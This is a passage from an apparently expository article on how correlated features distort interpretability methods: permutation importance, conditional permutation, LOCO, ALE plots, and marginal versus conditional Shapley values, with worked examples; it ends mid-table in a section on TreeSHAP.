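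A linear model isn't always safe either. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data (506 rows, 13 features). Permutation importance ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220, and gave the crime rate about 95. If these are squared errors, as in the paper's theory, then shuffling the zoning column made the model much worse than always guessing the average price, which would give an error of 84. When the replacements respected the dependence between features, the two scores dropped to 0.72 and 0.65. The random forest was the least affected of the three models. Its predictions are averages of prices it was trained on, so they can't leave the observed range, whereas the product of two features can become very large for an unrealistic house.

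Whether any of this counts as an error depends on what the user wants to describe. The forest in the two-feature case does respond to $x_2$ in the corners, so its permutation importance describes that forest accurately. But it's a poor estimate of how the outcome depends on $x_2$, which is what Hooker and colleagues want to know. They explicitly exclude audits of a fixed model. An auditor might accept the score, although it would still be odd to rank features by the model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

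### Conditional permutation

One fix is to draw the replacement value from the feature's distribution conditional on the other features, so that it fits the rest of the row. Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008. As Hooker and colleagues describe it, the method divides the data into cells using each tree's split points on the other features, then shuffles the feature only within each cell. For the flats, this would mean swapping room counts only between flats of similar size.

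*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a version that works with any model. A regression first predicts feature $j$ from the other features. The method then shuffles the residuals, which are the parts that the regression failed to predict, and adds them back to the predictions:

$$\tilde x_{ij} = \hat\nu(x_{i,-j}) + \big(x_{ij} - \hat\nu(x_{i,-j})\big)^{\text{shuffled}}$$

where $\hat\nu$ is the regression. In the five-flat example, a straight line predicts 1.07 rooms for flat A, and flat C has 0.16 more rooms than the line predicts. If flat A receives flat C's residual, it ends up with 1.22 rooms, where the plain shuffle gave it six. One such shuffle of all five residuals gives the room count an importance of 3.6, compared with 56 before.

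Shuffled residuals can produce impossible values, such as a flat with 1.22 rooms, and Borgonovo and colleagues point out that they can also push a value outside the feature's possible range. To keep every value within range, they convert each feature to a normal scale, shuffle the residuals there, and convert back using the observed percentiles. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between features. In the ten-feature simulation, this brought the scores of the linear model and the network close to the correct conditional values, with more scatter for the forest. But the simulation was a favourable test because it generates its dependence from a Gaussian copula. On the housing data, a variant that used knockoffs (artificial copies of features that keep their correlations with the other features) left the zoning score at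 54.

Conditional permutation requires one extra regression for each feature. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* concedes that this may seem strange for a method meant to avoid retraining, but argues that a simple regression can be enough. Comparing the scores with those from plain permutation is also a useful diagnostic. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for inflated scores, simulated a dataset with two correlated features. Plain permutation gave these features much higher scores than conditional permutation did, while the two methods roughly agreed on the independent features.

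Sometimes the other features completely determine a feature's value. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from telescopes that record faint flashes of light in the atmosphere. One feature, the density of the image, is calculated from three others as $\log_{10}(\text{size}/(\text{width} \times \text{length}))$. Shuffling the density column produces events whose density contradicts their own size, width and length. Conditional permutation avoids this, but each row has only one possible density, so the column never changes and its importance is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

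### Leaving a feature out and retraining

A second repair avoids altered inputs altogether. LOCO, the method behind R-LOCO, trains a new model without feature $j$ and measures how much worse it predicts. In the form that *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives, the score on $n$ test rows is

$$LOCO_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without the feature. Both models see only real rows. The cost is one training run per feature, which is trivial for a small forest but prohibitive for a large network. The score also describes what the learning method can do without the feature, and no longer says how the original model uses it. A bank that must explain the model it has already deployed may find that this answers the wrong question.

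Retraining adds noise because two training runs can differ by chance. *AICO* (2025) compared several tests of whether a feature matters and found that LOCO labelled irrelevant features as significant substantially more often than the other methods.

Permute-and-relearn is a variation that shuffles the column in the training data and then trains a new model. The shuffled column is useless for prediction, but keeping it means both models have the same number of features, which makes them easier to compare statistically. Hooker and colleagues applied the method to hourly data from a bicycle-hire scheme, using a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features. For many features, the ranking was similar to that of ordinary permutation importance, but temperature ranked high with ordinary permutation and quite low with permute-and-relearn. The dataset also records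 how warm it felt, so the retrained forest could probably use that instead of the measured temperature. Someone who selected features by ordinary permutation might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly harming the later analysis, although nobody knows the correct ranking for real data like these.

Permute-and-relearn can also fail as a statistical test. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to their linear simulation, each with a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original ten features but no information of its own about the outcome. A test at the 5% level should find the noise features, as a group, significant about 5% of the time. With shuffled replacements, the rate was much higher in many settings, especially when there were many noise features. Shuffling had broken their correlation with the original features as well as their link to the outcome, so the two forests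 differed in more than the information available to them. Replacements from the true conditional distribution, or from knockoffs, brought the rate back to about 5%. Hooker and colleagues therefore regard conditional replacement followed by retraining as the best standard, although it requires two extra models for each feature.

### What the repaired scores measure

The repairs change what the score measures, even for a model that extrapolates perfectly. Hooker and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that, with squared error and enough data, conditional replacement and all the retraining methods have the same target:

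$$E\Big[\big(f(x) - f_{-j}(x_{-j})\big)^2\Big], \qquad f_{-j}(x_{-j}) = E\big[f(x) \mid x_{-j}\big]$$

This is the part of the prediction that the other features can't supply. Conditional permutation without retraining gives twice this amount, because randomly replacing a feature's value adds noise as well as removing information. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also treats LOCO and conditional permutation as equivalent under squared error.

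In a linear model with two normally distributed features of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, each feature explains a share $\rho^2$ of the other's variance and leaves $1 - \rho^2$ unexplained. For a feature with coefficient $\beta$, conditional permutation importance is therefore $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$, compared with $2\beta^2$ for ordinary permutation. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional importance is 19% of the ordinary importance. The features in the ten-feature simulation are uniformly distributed instead of normal, but Borgonovo and colleagues calculated a similar drop for $x_1$, from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 with it.

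The table gives the exact scores for $y = x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon$ with two such features, assuming the model has learned the formula perfectly. The last column shows the increase in error when a new model is trained without either feature.

| Correlation | Ordinary permutation of $x_1$ | Conditional permutation of $x_1$ | Retraining without $x_1$ | Retraining without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
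| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

At a correlation of 0.99, LOCO gives each feature a score of 0.02, although removing both would raise the error by 3.98. Deleting both because each score is small would therefore make the model much less accurate. The alarm with a backup sensor had the same problem, but here the redundancy comes from the correlation in the data, since the formula needs both features.

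Redundancy can hide a feature's importance even when the outcome depends on that feature alone. *Disentangled Feature Importance* gives such a case, in which neither of two dependent features counts as important. Suppose that rents depend only on the district and that a dataset contains both the district and the postcode. Leaving out the district doesn't make rent predictions worse, because it can be inferred from the postcode, and neither does leaving out the postcode, because it adds nothing to what the district already tells us about rents.

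Defenders of the conditional scores can reply that these zeros correctly measure what a feature adds when all the others are available. A hospital needs to know this when deciding whether to stop paying for one of two similar blood tests. But a biologist who wants to know which substances are related to a disease would be seriously misled by a score near zero for a related substance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* has a third aim, which is to credit each feature with the signal it carries even when other features share it. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* derives the same contrast as the table, with LOCO scores falling as correlation rises and ordinary permutation scores unaffected, but deliberately does not favor either method. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) attributes serious shortcomings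 to both kinds of score and says they often give drastically different results for highly correlated features.

The reply seems right within its limits, but it doesn't justify relying on a forest's ordinary permutation score. The 2 in the table is the true formula's score. The forest's score would also include errors from the empty corners, so it isn't a reliable answer to either question. Hooker and colleagues note that dividing a linear model's conditional score by the share of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain corrects the score. For the table's third row, 0.38 divided by 0.19 gives 2 again. For other models the correction isn't exact.

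A user who has to choose features is safer deleting one at a time and recalculating importance after each deletion. In the third row, the importance of $x_2$ by retraining is only 0.19, but deleting it raises that of $x_1$ from 0.19 to 3.61, because $x_1$ now carries the signal for both. Ordinary permutation importance can mislead in the opposite direction. Hooker and colleagues warn that repeatedly deleting the feature it ranks lowest may keep several strongly correlated features that add little to one another, and discard others that predict more.

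Another option is to score correlated features as a group. Hooker and colleagues consider removing or permuting pairs together and then retraining the most reliable check they know of, because single-feature scores lack the information these joint tests provide. *iLOCO* (2025) quantifies this check by adding the two features' separate LOCO scores and subtracting the pair's score. In the table, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for independent features and 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42 at a correlation of 0.9. A strongly negative value indicates that the two features can replace each other, and a positive value indicates an interaction. A pair with both properties could score near zero, though, and three interchangeable features would still go unnoticed because removing any two leaves the third to supply the same information. Each pair also needs its own training run, so in practice users must choose in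 advance which groups to test.

### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence plots need a different fix because they show the shape of an effect as well as its size. Hooker and colleagues suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the value is plausible for that row, which requires an estimate of the conditional distribution. They warn that averaging only the solid parts could attribute the effect of one feature to another. The M plot, which shows the average prediction for real rows near each value, has the same problem. In the five-flat table, the average predicted price rises by 80 from one room to two, but only 20 of this comes from the extra room. The other 60 comes from the extra 20 m² of floor area.

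Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots as a solution, and published the method with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. The idea is to average small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. ALE divides the range of a feature into intervals. For each row in an interval, it moves the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, leaves everything else unchanged, and takes the difference between the two predictions. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

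$$\widetilde{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,x_{ij} \in I_k} \Big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\Big]$$

Here $I_k$ is the interval from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in it, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$. A final step shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero. For the flats, the floor area is the same in both predictions, so its contribution cancels and the curve rises by 20 per room. No flat's room count changes by more than the width of its interval, so the altered flats remain close to real ones.

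Apley tested this on 200 rows in which two features lay close to a diagonal line and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$. With a regression tree, the partial dependence plot was much too high for small values of $x_1$, because it averaged in the tree's predictions from the empty upper-left corner. The ALE curve stayed close to the true line. He then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The networks were almost as accurate as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated $R^2$ between 0.965 and 0.975, yet many of their partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time. A model can therefore predict held-out rows accurately and still produce a misleading partial dependence plot. With 50 grid points, a partial dependence plot also needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE.

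But if the features interact as well as depend on each other, the shape of an ALE curve changes with their correlation. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, shows this for the formula $200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and $x_2$ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The partial dependence plot for $x_2$ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5 at any correlation. The table shows the slope of the ALE curve at three values of $x_2$, calculated from her formulas.

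| Correlation | Slope at $x_2 = 40$ | Slope at $x_2 = 50$ | Slope at $x_2 = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

The function is the same in all three rows. With a positive correlation, observations with a small $x_2$ also tend to have a small $x_1$, which makes the effect of $x_2$ weaker. The ALE curve correctly shows the effect among observations that exist, but a reader could easily mistake its bend for a curved effect of $x_2$ alone. The partial dependence plot shows the effect for an average $x_1$, provided the model extrapolates well. Apley discusses a similar example, $x_1x_2$, and considers the choice between the two curves largely academic, because nobody should interpret single-feature effects in isolation when the interaction is strong. Grömping proposes separate partial dependence plots for groups of observations,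 which show the interaction and can also reduce the distortion from strong correlation.

ALE software usually puts the same number of rows in each interval, so a feature with a few very high values gets some very wide intervals. The resulting plots can look odd, according to *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book. Wide intervals also bring back the original problem, because they move rows further from their real values. *RHALE* (2023) discusses a variant that uses the model's derivatives at the real rows and so never alters an input, but it works only for models that have derivatives, which excludes trees. Categories such as months or districts need an order before ALE can add up effects across them, and a different order gives a different plot.

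ALE is also hard to convert into an importance score. Borgonovo and colleagues derived two such scores and tested them on the ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9. One gave values and a ranking far from the correct conditional ones. The other was the same for all five features with a coefficient of 1, which matches the formula but doesn't reflect the redundancy between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

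In his chapter, Molnar warns against reading an ALE curve across intervals when features are strongly correlated. The left end of the curve for room count comes from small flats and the right end from large ones. Each section shows how the predicted price changes when a flat of that kind gains or loses a room, but the full rise from one room to six doesn't describe how the predicted price of any particular flat would change.

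## Should Shapley values fill in missing features independently or conditionally?

Flat E's rooms received a marginal Shapley value of 56 and a conditional one of 121, for the same model and the same data. The choice between the two is easy to miss, because SHAP's definition and its usual calculation differ. Lundberg and Lee defined the value function as the conditional expectation on the left and approximated it by the marginal one on the right:

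$$E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \;\approx\; E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

With dependent features the gap can be large, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which formula an explanation should use.

### An unused feature can get nearly half the credit

For example, suppose a model uses only one of its two features, $f = x_1$. Both features are standard normal, their correlation is 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the Shapley values must sum to 1. The table gives the value function for each set of known features.

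| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal version sets $x_2$ to 1 but still draws $x_1$ from all rows, so the average prediction stays at 0. The conditional version draws $x_1$ only from rows in which $x_2$ is 1, where it averages 0.9. Each Shapley value is the average of two contributions, one for each order in which the features can arrive:

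$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(1) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0) = 0$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0.1) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.45$$

The conditional version gives nearly half the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, the marginal values are $x_1$ and 0, and the conditional values are $x_1 - 0.45x_2$ and $0.45x_2$. Both versions give the same values at (1, 0), but at (0.45, 1), a fairly ordinary row, the conditional version gives all the credit to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$.

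The unused feature gets the larger conditional score whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $0.9x_2$, which happens in about 36% of rows. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, ran almost the same example with a correlation of 0.85. Conditional values ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of 500 inputs, while marginal values never ranked it first.

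### When the model is erratic away from the data

We can now change the model where there are hardly any data. It still returns $x_1$ when the two features differ by at most 1.5, but returns $x_1 + 5x_2$ otherwise. Fewer than one real row in 1,000 has a difference that large, so a test set would probably not reveal the change. The prediction for the input (1, 1) is still 1.

The marginal calculation does run into the altered region. With $x_1$ fixed at 1 and $x_2$ drawn from all rows, 31% of the draws differ from $x_1$ by more than 1.5. The average prediction when only $x_1$ is known falls from 1 to −0.67, and when only $x_2$ is known it rises from 0 to 1.57. The marginal Shapley values become

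$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-0.67) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.57) = -0.62, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.57) + \tfrac12(1 + 0.67) = 1.62$$

A user would conclude that $x_1$ lowered the prediction and that $x_2$ accounts for more than the whole prediction. The conditional values still round to 0.55 and 0.45 because the conditional draws almost never fall in the altered region.

Taufiq and colleagues tested a model of this kind, which added $5x_2$ outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Marginal Shapley values ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the inputs. They built this fault in deliberately, and an ordinary forest or network will usually extrapolate less extremely. But a similar fault could arise unintentionally, because nothing in normal training controls the predictions outside that region.

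### The argument for conditioning

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that the value function should resemble the prediction for this input when we know only some of its features. Under squared error, the conditional expectation is the best such guess. In the example, someone who knows only $x_2$ and guesses $0.9x_2$ has a mean squared error of 0.19. The marginal version always gives 0, which has an error of 1. On this view, $x_2$'s attribution of 0.45 is justified because knowing $x_2$ tells us a lot about the prediction.

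Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, add that a model's formula can be a poor guide to its behaviour. When features constrain each other, many formulas give the same predictions on every real row. These formulas share the same conditional values but differ in their marginal values. The table shows both versions for three models at the input (1, 1), again with a correlation of 0.9.

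| Model | Marginal values of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional values of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the three models become indistinguishable on real data. Their conditional values all approach 0.5 for both features, while their marginal values differ as much as before.

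The choice matters when one of the features is a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its global marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar. An auditor who saw only the marginal values might have concluded that the new network had stopped treating men and women differently.

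I'd expect the conditional version to raise a different problem for the same auditor, which the table already contains.

The model doesn't use $x_2$, but the feature's conditional Shapley value is 0.45 whether the developers chose $x_1$ as a disguised proxy for $x_2$ or for unrelated reasons. Conditional values therefore can't distinguish a model that uses a sensitive attribute from one whose inputs merely correlate with it.

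Frye and colleagues also compared the two versions on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features, in which a hidden variable set all the features of a normal row near 0 or all near 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, found every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values failed more often because filling in features of a "near 0" row from a "near 1" row creates an artificial outlier.

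In another experiment, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. Theory predicts this agreement, because if a model has learned the true probabilities, its conditional value function is the best forecast of the outcome from the known features. Like retraining scores, conditional values therefore describe the data more than the model.

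Some researchers want that. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) study 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes influence the stage of the disease, which predicts relapse. A model that includes the stage gains little from the genes, so doctors could wrongly conclude that the genes are irrelevant. The researchers use asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_2$ in the example is a gene's activity and $x_1$ is the disease stage it influences, the only permitted order is $x_2$ then $x_1$, and the conditional values become 0.9 for the gene and 0.1 for the stage. The marginal values remain 0 and 1 in any order, so the method needs conditional values.

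### The argument for the marginal version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right definition all along. Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that $x_2$ is 1, we learn something about $x_1$. If we type a 1 into the model's second input, we learn nothing about $x_1$, and its distribution stays as it was. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes $do$ for setting a value,

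$$E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. It ignores only the dependence between the known features and the unknown ones. The unknown values in each sample still come from the same real row, so any dependence among the unknown features remains.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish real features from the numbers entered into a model, to answer the objection that changing one real feature often changes others. Adding rooms to a flat usually adds floor area, but the model receives the two as separate numbers, and either can change alone. The explanation concerns only how these inputs cause the output, so it doesn't have to account for how the real features influence each other.

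For $f = x_1$, the argument supports attributing 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second, since changing the second cannot affect the output. Janzing and colleagues make the same point with two binary features that are always equal. The model uses only the first, but each feature has a conditional Shapley value of 0.25 when both equal 1.

This is consistent with the basic property of Shapley values that a feature which contributes nothing gets zero, because that property applies to the value function $v$, not to the model $f$. Conditioning makes $v$ depend on $x_2$ even though $f$ does not, because knowing $x_2$ improves the guess about $x_1$. The uniqueness theorem behind SHAP therefore can't settle the dispute, since it applies only after someone has chosen $v$.

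Marginal values are harder to defend for the erratic model. Its values of −0.62 and 1.62 correctly describe the whole function, which does respond to $x_2$ when the features are far apart. A programmer looking for bugs might find them useful, but they don't help someone who asks why the model returned 1 for an ordinary row. Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal values are not even a controlled study of the formula, because they mix its behaviour on real rows with its behaviour elsewhere.

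According to Janzing and colleagues, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) had already shown that conditional values can credit an irrelevant feature. That paper mainly considers a third option, filling in missing features from a single baseline. For the erratic model, a baseline of (0, 0) gives Shapley values of 1 and 0, since none of the mixed inputs has a difference above 1.5. The equally realistic baseline (−1, −1) gives −3 and 5. Using a single baseline avoids estimating any distribution, but it can still produce inputs unlike the data.

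Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to averaging over any distribution. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each equal to 1 or 2, and the input to be explained is (2, 2). If $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of rows and $x_2$ is 2 in only 10%, the features get 0.1 and 0.9, although the formula treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because a rare value moves the prediction further from its average. Their reply seems right for a score that explains a difference from the average. Marginal and conditional values are equal when features are independent, so the example gives no reason to prefer either.

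### Two quantities or one?

The results of experiments on linear models depend heavily on how a correct answer is defined. Aas and colleagues explained a model that adds three normally distributed features, and treated the exact conditional Shapley values as the truth. Ordinary (marginal) Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every conditional method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

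Janzing and colleagues also used linear models with correlated normal features, and found the marginal version more accurate. They defined the true attribution as $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient. This is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the conditional version could match it only by chance. A further test on smartphone sensor data used the same definition and estimated the conditional distributions from the data, so its errors combine the difference in definition with estimation error. Neither paper's experiments can show that its target is the right one.

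*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes marginal values as true to the model, in the sense that a feature the model doesn't use gets a value of zero, and conditional values as true to the data. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also treats them as two different quantities, neither of which is always preferable. In Gnasso's view, conditional values are relevant when asking which features carry information about the prediction, and marginal values when asking what happens if someone intervenes on those features.

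Gnasso studies a global score. It measures how much of the variation in predictions a set of features leaves unexplained, and uses Shapley's formula to divide the reduction among the features:

$$V(S) = -E\big[(f(X) - v(S; X))^2\big]$$

When $f = x_1$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, knowing $x_2$ reduces the unexplained variance from 1 to 0.19. The conditional scores are 0.595 for $x_1$ and 0.405 for $x_2$, and the marginal scores are 1 and 0.

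His simulation used the model $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, which ignores $x_2$, and set the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8. Both scores were estimated from the same 500 rows. The table shows the exact scores and the share of 60 repetitions in which a 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Feature | Conditional score | Interval excludes 0 | Marginal score | Interval excludes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
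| $x_1$ | 2.72 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| $x_2$ (unused) | 1.28 | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Both methods worked as intended but reached opposite conclusions about $x_2$. This model is linear and behaves just as well off the data as on it, so the results differ only because the methods measure different things. Gnasso presents his simulations as a concrete demonstration of the harm extrapolation does, but showing that harm requires an example like the erratic model.

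The result also affects how to read Gnasso's applications to concrete strength and Californian house prices. In each dataset, the conditional scores of all eight features were statistically significant, but a feature's score can be significant just because the feature is correlated with one that the model uses. Gnasso describes his scores as showing the model's internal use of features, which seems too strong, since $x_2$ was significant in every repetition even though the model never used it.

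Kumar and colleagues reject both versions as measures of importance in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020). The running example partly supports this view. The conditional value of 0.45 is misleading if "important" means that changing the feature would change the output, and the marginal value of 0 is misleading if it means that knowing the feature helps to predict the output. For the erratic model, the marginal values also don't describe the response near (1, 1). Both versions are still usable if the user states the narrower question that the chosen version answers instead of calling features "important".

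### Estimating the conditional distribution

In the running example, the conditional distribution is known exactly. In practice, practitioners have to estimate it for every set of known features, and ten features have 1,022 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. Errors in these estimates affect the explanation. If the estimated correlation is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the unused feature gets 0.40 instead of 0.45.

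Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP with several estimators. The simplest assumes that all the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The unknown features then have a normal distribution too, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$$

where $\mu$ holds the average of each feature and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances. For $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$, this gives the 0.9 used above. A second estimator uses a Gaussian copula, which can handle skewed features such as income.

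The empirical method is an option when the dependence itself is far from normal. It weights real rows by how closely their known features match the input. The weight of a row at distance $D$ is $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ works like LIME's kernel width. In the running example, the estimate of $v$ when only $x_2$ is known averages $0.9/(1+\sigma^2)$.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Estimated $v$ for $x_2$ alone | Credit to the unused $x_2$ |
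|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| infinite | 0 | 0 |

An infinite bandwidth weights all rows equally, which gives marginal Shapley values. A small bandwidth has less bias but relies on fewer rows. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 2,000 rows, the estimate is about as noisy as an average of 170 rows. Changing the bandwidth can therefore move an explanation from conditional to marginal values, and a user who doesn't check it may not know where between them the reported score lies.

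Aas and colleagues tried choosing the bandwidth with a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity. This worked better than a fixed 0.1 in their linear experiment, but the search should ideally be repeated for every subset and every prediction. Close matches also become rare as the number of known features grows. The empirical method, which uses real rows, worked very well with only a few known features, but the normal and copula methods did better with more. Their combined approach therefore uses the empirical method for up to three known features and one of the other two beyond that.

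Data with many features need a more flexible method. Frye and colleagues trained a generative model to produce plausible values for any set of missing features. They also trained an alternative model that predicts the value function directly, which is more stable but provides no filled-in rows to inspect. Taufiq and colleagues object that this alternative is even harder to learn than the model being explained. With either approach, the explanation depends on the accuracy of a second black-box model.

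In simulations of his global score, Gnasso used the copula method with 500 rows and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true score. With independent features, the intervals contained it between 91% and 96% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, as in the running example, they contained it 73% of the time for one of the correlated features and 68% for the other. With more data, the scores converged to the right values, but the intervals still missed too often because the calculated standard errors were too small. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, he recommends scoring the correlated features as a group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

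The copula can also have the wrong shape. When Gnasso generated two features that were most strongly dependent at low values, the normal copula missed this pattern. It underestimated one feature's score by 0.11 and overestimated the other's by 0.09, and the intervals contained the true scores only 80% and 88% of the time. Gnasso proves an upper limit on this bias, which shrinks to zero as the assumed copula approaches the true one, but users usually won't know how far apart the two are.

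### Restricting marginal values to the data manifold

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones, as the marginal version does, but discards any resulting input outside a region $Z$ that contains nearly all the data:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\big]$$

The region can be either all points whose density is above a chosen threshold or the smallest area that holds a chosen share of the data. In practice, a classifier predicts whether each filled-in row falls inside the region. This is simpler than estimating a conditional distribution for every subset of features, and the calculation needs no other model.

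In the running example, let $Z$ contain all points at which the features differ by at most 1.5. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the calculation keeps values of $x_1$ between −0.5 and 2.5, which average 0.49. The Shapley values are then 0.76 for $x_1$ and 0.24 for $x_2$. The erratic model has the same Shapley values because it differs from $x_1$ only outside $Z$. The unused feature, $x_2$, still gets some credit because discarding unrealistic rows restores part of the dependence that the marginal version removes.

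The amount depends on the size of the region. If the region shrinks to differences of at most 0.88, which covers 95% of real rows, the values change to 0.61 and 0.39. If it grows without limit, they return to 1 and 0, and the protection against erratic behaviour disappears. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy. The region's size is another setting for the user to report, and it has no obviously correct value.

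In their simulation, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of inputs with the well-behaved model and about 10% with the erratic one, the lowest rate of any method for that model. But the benchmark was again the marginal Shapley values of the well-behaved model, so the test assumes that an unused feature should get zero attribution.

They also tested ManifoldShap on criminal-justice data from 6,172 defendants in Florida, with a classifier that used only race on realistic rows and switched to made-up columns elsewhere. Both marginal and conditional values ranked one of the made-up columns first more often than race. Marginal values did so because they queried the classifier on unrealistic rows, and conditional values did so because the made-up columns correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first.

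Another fix multiplies each prediction by the density of the data at that point, so that predictions where data is sparse get little weight. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can give a score of zero to the only feature the model uses. For two independent standard normal features and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, the density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model, so the product depends only on $x_2$.

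### TreeSHAP's two modes

TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees and forests, has two modes. The interventional mode computes marginal Shapley values from background data. The path-dependent mode uses no background data. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

This can look like conditioning, but how closely depends on the tree's structure. Suppose two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 in half of the rows and agree in 90% of all rows. Two trees both compute $f = x_1$. One splits only on $x_1$. The other splits on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ in each branch, as a tree in a random forest might if $x_1$ wasn't available for its first split. For the input (1, 1), both trees give a prediction 0.5 above the average.

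| | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
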